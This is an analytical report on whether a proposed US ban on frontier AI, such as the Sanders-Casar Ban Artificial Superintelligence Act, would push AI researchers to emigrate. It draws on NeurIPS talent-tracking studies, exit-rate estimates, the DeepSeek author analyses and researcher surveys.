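# International mobility of AI researchers in response to national research restrictions

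## The claim that a national AI ban would send researchers abroad

Members of the US Congress have proposed halting the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the large training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, in which a model learns from data. Other countries would be free to continue. A common objection is that researchers would therefore continue their work abroad, and the country with the ban would lose its experts to competitors. Scientists move abroad for pay, family and better laboratories, and occasionally because a law has stopped their work at home.

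The objection has some force on its face. Few people have trained a frontier model, and part of what they know is tacit, meaning that papers and code do not record it. A government that shuts down data centers cannot easily stop experienced engineers from emigrating. Engineers who leave, however, lose the chips, colleagues and employer that made their experience useful. Past restrictions on other fields provide some evidence, the most famous being the limits the United States placed on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001. But the claim that a ban would drive researchers abroad is too vague to test as it stands, because it could refer to several quite different laws and several different responses by researchers.

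### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The current example is a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Sanders's office announced on September 3, 2026, that the bill was coming, and the two lawmakers unveiled it on September 23. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

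The Sanders bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also impose a pause on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, the same threshold that European Union law uses to single out the most powerful general-purpose models. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has clear rules. After that, companies could develop or sell these systems only under a charter from the department.

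A further prohibition may matter more to working researchers than either of these. Del Schlangen pointed out in the magazine Reason in November 2026 that under the bill no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of the six is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors themselves have described current models as able to automate research, Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories build today. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems. A ban on present-day frontier models would end the current work of whole companies, giving many more researchers a reason to leave than a ban on a hypothetical machine would.

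*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the plan, lists maximum penalties of 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Schlangen writes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who stayed in the country and worked on something close to what the ban prohibits would therefore run some risk of prison even without intending to violate it.

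A US citizen who emigrated first and did the forbidden research afterwards would probably be beyond the Act. Its wording, "no person", is broad, but US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The sponsors' summary mentions no provision for citizens abroad. To address development overseas, it lists international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls. By contrast, the federal prohibition on unlawful nuclear weapons work, whose penalties the sponsors compare to their own prison term, expressly applies to people inside or outside the United States. The Act's penalties also cover attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions, however, and a prosecutor might try to apply that word to a planned relocation. A person who stayed in the United States and paid for the work abroad could fall under the ban on funding.

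### Three kinds of restriction

On this reading, the Act is a *ban on the work*, meaning a rule that makes a kind of research illegal within a country, whoever pays for it. The distinction matters because much of the historical evidence comes from a weaker kind of rule, and governments can also impose a stronger one.

The weaker kind of restriction is a *funding limit*, which withholds public money from a type of research but leaves the research legal. The stem cell policy of 2001 is an example. A biologist who lost federal support could continue the same experiments if a foundation, a company or a state government paid for them. The effect of a funding limit depends on how much a field relies on public money. Frontier AI relies mostly on private money, so a limit on federal grants would scarcely affect the companies that train the largest models. One reason for caution in applying results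 from stem cell research to AI is that scientists who stayed under a funding limit could still do the work at home with other funding, an option that a ban on the work would remove.

The stronger kind of rule binds the *person*, either by following citizens or residents abroad or by stopping them from leaving. For example, a bill that Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025 would prohibit US persons from advancing AI capabilities within China (GovInfo, 2025). The bill would leave frontier AI legal in the United States and restrict only help to one rival. ("Rival" here means a country whose gain in frontier AI the restricting country wants to prevent. An "ally" is one whose gain it would tolerate, or which might join the ban.) A legislature could combine a rule of this kind with a ban on the work, which would have very different effects from the ban alone, but some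 researchers would still not be covered. In US law, "US person" usually means citizens, permanent residents and US companies. That generally excludes a Chinese or Indian researcher who worked in California on a temporary visa and then went home, and a large share of the AI researchers in the United States came from other countries.

### What a restricted researcher can do

Emigration is one of at least six ways researchers can respond to a national restriction. They can also comply and change topic, find other funding, move to a part of the same country with more favorable rules or funders, stay and collaborate with a foreign group that does the restricted part, or follow an employer that relocates. Which of these are lawful depends on the kind of restriction.

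| Response | Funding limit | Ban on the work | Ban on the work plus a rule that binds the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change topic | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Same work, other money | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Same work, elsewhere in the country | Legal, and useful if a state or private funder there will pay | Illegal | Illegal |
| Collaborate across the border | Legal, with private money | Doubtful: the share done at home may itself be an offence | Illegal for those the rule covers |
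| Move abroad and continue | Legal | Legal | Illegal for those the rule covers |
| Follow an employer abroad | Legal | Legal, unless the law treats relocation as evasion | Illegal for those the rule covers |

The middle column contains the best argument for expecting an exodus. A national ban closes the two easiest ways of continuing the same work, so moving abroad is the main lawful way left. Most researchers would not necessarily take it. They can change topic under every kind of rule, and this may be easier in AI than in other sciences, since someone who can train a frontier model can also train a small one for drug discovery or weather forecasting. Under a pause, they can also wait. A researcher who expects the pause to last six months is unlikely to move abroad, but one who expects it to last ten years might. The Sanders-Casar pause has no set end date and would last until a condition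 is met.

An employer can move its research abroad in two ways. It can open a laboratory in another country and take its staff along, or it can hire local people there and dismiss its staff at home, which is a form of offshoring. The work goes abroad in both cases, but a count of emigrating researchers would pick up only the first. The count would also include researchers who emigrate and take up something harmless.

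### The four links

The full claim is that a ban would send researchers to rival countries. This is true only if four conditions all hold.

1. Researchers leave the country because of the ban.
2. They go to a rival and not to an ally.
3. The rival admits them.
4. They add something that the rival lacked.

The number of researchers a ban sends to a rival country depends on how many leave because of it, what share of them want to go to the rival, and what share of those the rival admits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban restricts 2,000 people and 10 percent of them leave because of it. If a fifth of those 200 want to go to a rival, and the rival admits half of those who ask, 20 people arrive. Their effect depends more on what they know than on how many they are. Twenty competent engineers may add nothing to a country that already has thousands, but two people who know why a rival's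 largest training runs keep failing could save it a year. Critics and defenders of a ban could therefore agree on how many researchers would leave and still disagree about whether a rival would gain.

Each link is also hard to measure. Researchers move between countries all the time, so measuring the first requires counting only the departures that would not have happened without the restriction. Estimating that number takes a comparison group of similar researchers whom the restriction did not affect. The second link depends on which other countries have joined the ban, since an ally that adopts the same rule stops being a destination for the work. A researcher's destination may also change over time, for example from an ally at first to a rival three years later. Admission covers more than visas, because a government that suspects foreign researchers of spying may let them into the country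 but keep them out of its best laboratories. The last link depends on what the rival lacks, which may not be people. If it is short of advanced chips, more researchers will help it less.

Even if the researchers all went to allies, the restricting country would still have lost them, and might badly need them if it later lifted the ban. It could also lose foreign students and engineers who would have moved to the United States but now choose another country. Records of departures would not show that loss.

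### Positions in the public debate

Critics of a unilateral ban often warn about competition from other countries, but they do not always predict that researchers would emigrate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for AI regulation, opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before its text was public. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Marcus objects that the United States would stop while other countries continued, but does not predict in the post that researchers or laboratories would move. Marcus would accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, and favours a federal AI agency. For the pause, Marcus recommends wording from Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build stronger systems once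 they had demonstrated to a capable independent authority that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. That version would give researchers a lawful way to resume the work in the United States, and so perhaps a reason to stay.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, came closer to the claim in its response to an earlier proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that a US moratorium would have no force in other countries, where governments and companies would keep investing, and that the resulting "advances, know-how, and job creation"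 would put the United States at a disadvantage. This predicts that AI work would grow abroad, but not that American researchers would move there, since foreign researchers could fill the new jobs. Another argument in the piece implies that researchers would have less reason to leave. Brookings held that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power have endless lawful uses. If so, a determined researcher could break the rule at home instead of moving.

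The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), a think tank that usually opposes restrictions on technology, warned that the Sanders-Casar ban would hand China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. President Trump sees the stakes in similar terms. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he declared that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China by a lot. On this view, even a small transfer of expertise could be decisive, but people who think that nobody can control superintelligence would see a rival's building it first as a danger rather than a victory.

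Supporters of the ban have mostly answered this claim by calling for international agreement. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping of China on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence, and the bill would require the new department to pursue such agreements with the State Department. If China signed and complied, a researcher who moved there would face the same prohibition. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before an agreement exists. In reply, Casar criticized the alternative of voluntary commitments by companies, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a March bill to stop the construction of new data centers, cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei,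 as backing a pause or slowdown if other countries do the same. A unilateral ban would not meet that condition. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, took a middle position. He praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach", and had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

Some of the people the ban would restrict support it. Cappelletti quotes two supporters of the bill: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. People with such views have little reason to move abroad because of the ban. However, a handful of signatures cannot show how common these views are among those who train the largest models.

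The other answer is that a government has more hold over companies than over any one employee's travel plans, because a frontier laboratory needs capital, chips and customers. The Sanders-Casar plan's penalties for circumvention threaten US companies that might shift training runs to a foreign subsidiary, and its export controls could deny chips to whoever hosted them. The March bill similarly included controls on advanced chips bound for countries that lack protections of their own. The AI Sovereignty Act, which Rep. Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in September 2025, is milder. It would give the Commerce Department 240 days to report on which countries are receiving critical AI work from the United States and what has come back, according to the summary at congress.wiki (2025). Under the bill's text, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, the report would also cover foreign nationals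 who study or work on these technologies in the United States and later take their experience elsewhere.

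## Where top AI researchers work and how often they change country

Immigration statistics have no separate category for AI researchers, so most estimates of where they work and how often they move come from the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS, which accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. For each author of an accepted paper, analysts compare the countries of their first degree, graduate study and current job. They use the first degree as a proxy for nationality, so anyone who took one in China counts as a Chinese-origin researcher, whatever passport they hold. An "elite AI researcher" in this literature is an author of an accepted NeurIPS paper, who may be a second-year doctoral student. Most such authors have never worked at a frontier laboratory.

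MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences before it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took over the series.

### China's lead in 2025

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published the newest edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors, about 40 percent. They took the career histories from OpenReview, where authors submit their papers and enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results. In 2025, 41 percent of the group worked in China and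 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led China by 46 percent to 27 percent.

The Korean business daily 헤럴드경제 printed the counts behind these percentages in *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). Of 10,280 authors, 4,174 worked in China, 3,514 in the United States, 706 in Europe excluding the United Kingdom, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the United Kingdom and 271 in Singapore. The table below gives the percentages for the four largest, with 2022 figures in brackets for China and the United States. The 2022 workplace shares, to one decimal place, come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

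| Place | Authors with a first degree from there | Authors working there | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.4% (46.3%) | 40.6% (27.1%) | 68.7% (56.6%) |
| United States | 13.3% (19.8%) | 34.2% (46.4%) | 88.7% |
| Europe without the UK | 6.4% | 6.9% | 60.1% |
| South Korea | 5.7% | 4.7% | 77.2% |

The retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who work there at the time of measurement. It is highest for the United States, with only 155 of roughly 1,370 US-origin authors working elsewhere. Americans who want to work on AI have had little reason to leave because the country has most of the best-funded laboratories, but a ban on frontier AI would remove much of this advantage.

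The same study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The Korean counts show that these figures cover moves over whole careers, not one year's migration. China had 5,903 authors by origin. Subtracting the 1,847 who worked abroad and adding the 118 who came from elsewhere gives 4,174, exactly the number working in China. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in California in 2009 and never went back would be among the 1,847.

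Read this way, the figures are still useful for judging a ban. About 65 percent of the authors working in the United States, or 2,300 people, took their first degree in another country. They have already emigrated once, and many presumably still have relatives and citizenship elsewhere. China had 118 such authors, under 3 percent of its total. It keeps its own graduates and attracts very few from other countries, so the obvious candidates for a move from the United States to China are the roughly 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample.

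### The 30-to-1 ratio

Newspapers favored the study's ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China. At a single point in time, 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States for every US-origin researcher working in China. If about 1,250 Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States, as the Korean counts indicate, then only about 42 US-origin authors worked in China.

Some reports misread the ratio as a count of Chinese researchers returning home. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved from there to China. A summary line on *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times, describes the one researcher as making "the opposite journey",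 which could be misread the same way. If that reading were correct, only about 3 percent of Chinese researchers would ever have gone home, and a ban would have to overcome a very strong preference for staying in the United States.

The ratio does not measure how many researchers return home. A researcher who goes to college in Beijing, earns a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then takes a job in Shanghai counts in this dataset as a Chinese-origin researcher in China. That person appears on neither side of the ratio and raises China's retention rate as much as a classmate who never left. Some of the 42 "US-origin" researchers in China may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then returned.

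The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment presents the fall to 30 to 1 as a reduction in the imbalance. But the 2022 data included about 460 Chinese-origin authors in the United States, so the other group in the ratio had about ten people. Three more people in that group would have lowered the ratio to 36 to 1.

### Why China's share rose

China's share of the workforce depends on how many authors start out there and how many of those work there later, plus a small remainder of foreigners:

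- 2022: 46.3% × 56.6% + 0.9% = 27.1%
- 2025: 57.4% × 68.7% + 1.2% = 40.6%

About seven points of the 13.5-point rise came from the larger share of authors with a Chinese first degree, and about six came from the higher retention rate. Foreigners added a fraction of a point. Even if retention had not changed, China would have reached about 34 percent.

A higher retention rate could mean that fewer people left or that more came back. The Economist separated the two by applying MacroPolo's method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The share of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from roughly a third in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Among those with a graduate degree from abroad, it rose from 12 percent to 28 percent. But this group was shrinking, and by 2025 three-fifths of Chinese-origin authors had done their graduate study in China. At most two-fifths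 had studied abroad, so returnees made up no more than about 11 percent of all Chinese-origin authors. Some of them had already returned by 2019, so returnees account for less than 11 of the roughly 34 points by which the share working in China rose, and most of the rise came from people who did not leave.

Ma and Yang suggest two reasons: jobs in China's AI industry became easier to find, and US visa rules became tighter. They cannot separate these causes because their data record only where people are.

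The number of authors working in the United States clearly grew while the American share fell, because the conference more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. The falling share therefore does not mean that researchers left the country in large numbers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a 2022 sample of 867 authors on 186 papers, or 4.7 authors per paper. At that rate, the 2022 conference would have had about 5,800 authors working in the United States, against about 8,800 in 2025. This estimate is rough, since some people write more than one paper. The share of Chinese-origin authors who worked in the United States dropped from 32 percent to 21 percent, but there were so many more Chinese-origin authors in total that their share of all authors working there rose by 4 percentage points on the Carnegie figures.

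Researchers from other countries were also staying home more. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that 42 percent of elite researchers worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all Indian-origin researchers had gone abroad in 2019, but in 2022 a fifth worked in India.

### The yearly exit rate

Counting departures requires following the same people over time. Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the original MacroPolo study, and a colleague did this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Of the 675 authors sampled from the 2019 conference, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in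 other countries.

If the same proportion left every year, the yearly exit rate *r* would be about 2.3 percent, since (1 − *r*)⁶ = 0.87. The rate for moves to China alone would be about 1.8 percent a year.

These counts are small, so chance could have shifted them considerably. With 13 departures out of 100, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 21 percent over the six years, or 1.3 to 3.9 percent a year. For moves to China, the yearly range is roughly 0.9 to 3.1 percent. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 100 people as independent draws. MacroPolo sampled papers and then included all their authors, and coauthors often share a laboratory and sometimes an employer.

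The results also depend on how leaving is defined. The cohort consists of people at institutions headquartered in the United States, according to a methodology note to the article (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as having stayed, and one who joined a Chinese company's office in California would count as having gone to China. There are no figures on how often either happened. The first case makes it harder to judge the effect of a ban, because a company that moved its research abroad might take people with it without any of them changing employer.

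Sheehan and Zhuang describe delayed visa renewals, prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and suspicion of espionage during the six years, all of which might have pushed people out. Pandemic travel restrictions and a shortage of flights made moving harder. The 2.3 percent is an average over this whole period, and it combines students, who have to look for a job when they graduate, with established professors, who usually do not. By 2025, 41 of the 87 who stayed worked for US companies, 40 held professorships, and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

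Wider data on Chinese scientists point to somewhat more movement. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the figure is about 83 percent. That is an average loss of 3.7 percent a year, though it covers the years just after graduation, when people are most likely to move anyway.

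If the 2,000 restricted people in the earlier invented example behaved like the 2019 cohort, about 46 would leave in the first year without any ban. After four and a half years 200 would be gone, as many as the example attributed to the ban. The cohort is too small to reliably reveal a rise in departures. It has 100 people and loses two or three in a typical year, so even a doubling of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sheehan and Zhuang followed only Chinese-origin researchers, who have an unusually strong AI industry to go home to. Applying their figure to Americans or Europeans in the United States would require further evidence.

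### The researchers who went to China

Only ten people moved in six years, but they included two who founded companies, two who took leadership roles at large technology firms focused on AI, and five who became professors at some of China's top universities.

The best known is Yang Zhilin. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, then studied for a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest whose weights anyone can download. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open models. In the sample of 100, Yang counts the same toward the exit rate as someone who took a routine engineering job, even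 though his company competes with the American laboratories.

It is harder to say what China would have lacked if Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh, because other founders might have raised the same money and hired many of the same engineers. His case also provides little evidence about tacit knowledge from frontier training runs, because he trained at a university in the United States and learned to run a frontier laboratory by building one in China. He probably brought back research skill, a reputation and a network of collaborators instead.

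There is better evidence from other sciences that returnees raise the level of the people around them. Shihang Ru and three colleagues examined more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective chemistry, physics and life science journals between 2003 and 2022 for a 2026 working paper, which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises. They identified ethnically Chinese scientists by name and counted anyone whose affiliation moved from abroad to China as a returnee. Yearly returns grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

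Scientists who work with returnees may already be more internationally connected than the rest. To account for this, Ru and colleagues looked at local scientists who had co-authors abroad before they first wrote a paper with a returnee. The quality of these scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year of the joint paper and by about 15 percent three years later. One additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a gain of about 17 percent among local scientists who had never worked with one. I would rely less on that last result, if only because returnees can choose which institutions to join, and improving departments are attractive.

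The returnees' own performance also varied by field. Chemists who went back outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists fell behind theirs. The fields studied did not include AI, whose researchers depend on expensive chips as well as on colleagues. Still, the results make it reasonable to take into account a returnee's effect on others.

### DeepSeek's researchers

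In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 researchers who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model startled American competitors in January 2025. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to trace where each researcher had been, and found affiliations for 201 of them.

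More than half, 111 people, had never held an affiliation outside China. Another 49 had been at a US institution, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of them still had a US affiliation. The largest group among the 49, 19 people, started in China, went to the United States and possibly other countries, and then returned to China. Another 11 started in the United States and ended up in China. Only seven went from China to the United States and stayed.

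In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update through Stanford's Hoover Institution that covers seven papers and 356 authors. The proportions had barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved internationally, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 authors with any US affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

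Zegart and Johnston concluded from the first study that researchers trained in the United States "are not retained", whereas 87 percent of the 2019 cohort stayed. The studies' different samples can explain this apparent contradiction. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where Chinese-origin researchers in the United States went, while Zegart and Johnston looked at where contributors to a Chinese company's papers had previously been. Most of those contributors are bound to be in China, and the sample largely misses researchers who stayed in the United States, so the DeepSeek data cannot be used to calculate a US exit rate.

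OpenAlex also appears to have confused people who share a name. The US affiliations it assigns to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a maker of fuel cells and several drug companies. It records repeated moves between China and the United States for the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. Such mistakes add foreign experience that people never had, so the true share of authors who never left China is probably higher than the studies report. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China.

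The Hoover studies show that a rival company can come close to the frontier even if most of its staff never left China, which lowers the value of one more competent engineer from California. The DeepSeek authors with American experience were cited more than the rest, so they may have contributed more than their share. But their experience was largely academic, and the 2025 list of US institutions includes Google but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people who had trained frontier models in the United States began moving to China.

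### What the conference data miss

American companies have become more secretive, and researchers who stop publishing drop out of counts of NeurIPS authors even if they have not moved. In 2022 Google was the leading institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google had dropped to seventh and was the only company left in the top ten, with Peking University and Tsinghua in the first two places, 헤럴드경제 reported. Some of this change reflects real growth in China, but some surely reflects American laboratories publishing less. According to The Economist, Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies with open models have more reason to publish their methods. Each of these publishing differences would make China's share of authors larger than its share of talent.

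NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and four times as many in 2025, so having a paper accepted there is now a looser definition of "elite." For its 2022 edition, MacroPolo separately examined researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 percent of the field, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. That smaller group is probably a better guide to who matters at the frontier, though an excellent theorist may not know how to run a cluster of 100,000 chips.

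Comparisons between years are also difficult because Carnegie's pages give different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang give the United States 42 percent and China 28 percent, while the 2026 study gives 46 and 27. These differences are within the seven-point margin of error that MacroPolo stated for its 2022 sample, but the two pages do not appear to use the same sample. The 2026 comparison includes 1,460 Chinese-origin authors from 2022, and the percentages imply a total of over 3,000, whereas MacroPolo described a sample of 867 authors in total.

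Whether the share of Chinese-origin researchers in the American workforce rose or fell between 2022 and 2025 depends on which 2022 figure is used. The 2026 study shows a rise from about 32 percent to 36 percent. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's own 2022 figure of 38 percent, which would make the change a slight fall. China's overall lead in 2025 is better supported, since The Economist also found it in a separate sample, with 37 percent of authors in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones.

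The 2025 data may also not fully reflect the latest changes to US visas and research funding, because many of the authors chose where to study or work several years earlier, before those changes, as IANS pointed out.

Roughly 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China. Data on the frontier laboratories themselves are limited. The Economist looked up 483 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the list included marketing, design and leadership staff. According to a leaked list of researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab", half were from China. The share of frontier researchers who could return to China might be anywhere between 15 and 50 percent, and it probably differs considerably between companies.

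## What researchers say about leaving and how many leave

No country has yet banned frontier AI, so nobody can count the researchers who leave because of such a ban. The alternative is to ask researchers what they would do. Surveys about leaving a country are common, and some of the percentages are startling. How far to trust these figures depends on how many of the people who talk of leaving actually go, and two recent episodes in the United States let us check.

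### The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers

In *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) completed the questionnaire. In one question, they listed about ten countries and asked respondents to mark each one where they put their chance of moving, to take a job or to study, above 25 percent over the next three years.

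Among respondents who lived elsewhere, 58 percent named the United States. The United Kingdom came next with 35 percent, followed by Canada with 28, Switzerland with 25, France with 16 and China with 10. About half of the respondents whose first degree was from China would consider moving there, compared with about 5 percent of the others. So an American or European who left the United States at that time would probably have gone to an allied country.

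These answers are out of date, since they predate the pandemic, ChatGPT and most of the growth of China's AI industry. Newer surveys cover related groups. ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, describes a survey of Chinese students in US science and engineering programs. The students split roughly evenly between planning to stay and planning to go home. A decade earlier, 87 percent had expected to stay.

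Zwetsloot's team also asked what would matter in a decision to move abroad. Respondents could tick as many reasons as they liked:

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends and family in the destination | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
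| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The last figure rises to 40 percent among people in the United States who earned their first degree in another country. Respondents living in Asia cared much less than the rest about political climate and about friends and family. The list of reasons did not include pay or a law against one's own research, although "professional opportunities" could cover both. Nearly everyone chose that reason, and a ban would reduce those opportunities.

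In a 2011 survey of 16,504 scientists in 16 countries, not including China, people who had already moved gave similar answers. The scientists worked in biology, chemistry, materials and earth science. In every country, immigrants ranked career prospects and the quality of colleagues first, and family reasons or fringe benefits last. But scientists who had returned home ranked personal or family reasons first. If the same holds in AI, a ban would weaken foreign researchers' reasons for having come to the United States but not their reasons for going home.

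Zwetsloot and colleagues compared their respondents with 446 people who had not replied. The two groups were similar in most respects, though respondents were slightly more likely to work in universities and slightly less likely to have the strongest citation records. The comparison cannot show whether the groups held different views about moving. Only 109 respondents worked solely in industry, compared with 360 solely in academia, so the results provide little evidence about the staff of frontier laboratories.

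Nobody followed the 524 respondents to see who moved, but the answers of those with Chinese first degrees can be roughly tested. If half of this group each had more than a one-in-four chance of moving to China within three years, at least 12.5 percent should have gone. Of the 100 researchers in the United States whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, ten went to China in six years, or about 5 percent in three. On these figures, respondents overstated their chances by a factor of at least two and a half. The pandemic closed borders a few months after the survey, which accounts for some of the gap. The samples are also small (84 respondents had a Chinese first degree, and some of those already lived in China) and do not match exactly, since some respondents lived in Europe or Canada.

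### Plans at graduation

Stated plans are a better guide when people are about to choose a job anyway. The US government asks new doctoral graduates whether they intend to stay in the country. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared those intentions with where graduates later published, using dissertations from 1980 to 2019. About 10 percent of graduates were publishing from another country after five years and 25 percent after fifteen, consistent with their stated intentions. For dissertations related to AI, the fifteen-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent.

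The method tracks only graduates who keep publishing, so it misses those who stopped after joining companies. As a rough estimate, a fifth or more of a generation of AI PhD graduates would leave the United States within fifteen years even without a ban.

Shvadron and colleagues also looked at who used the emigrants' research. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the patent citations to papers that emigrants wrote before leaving, and about 50 percent of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2 percent to 10 percent. American firms remained by far the largest users because they could read the papers. They would not be able to read about methods that a frontier laboratory abroad kept secret.

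### Chinese-origin scientists after 2018

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin, often for not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions in their applications for federal grants. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021 his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges.

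The Initiative made ordinary academic work feel legally dangerous for one group of people, though it did not ban any research or take public money away from a field. The criminal penalties of a ban on frontier AI might have a similar effect on people doing permitted work.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at US universities answered a survey that Xie's team designed for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's case. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country. Junior faculty were more inclined to leave than full professors. The often-quoted figure of 72 percent who did not feel safe as researchers includes 21 percent who were unsure. Eighty-nine percent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

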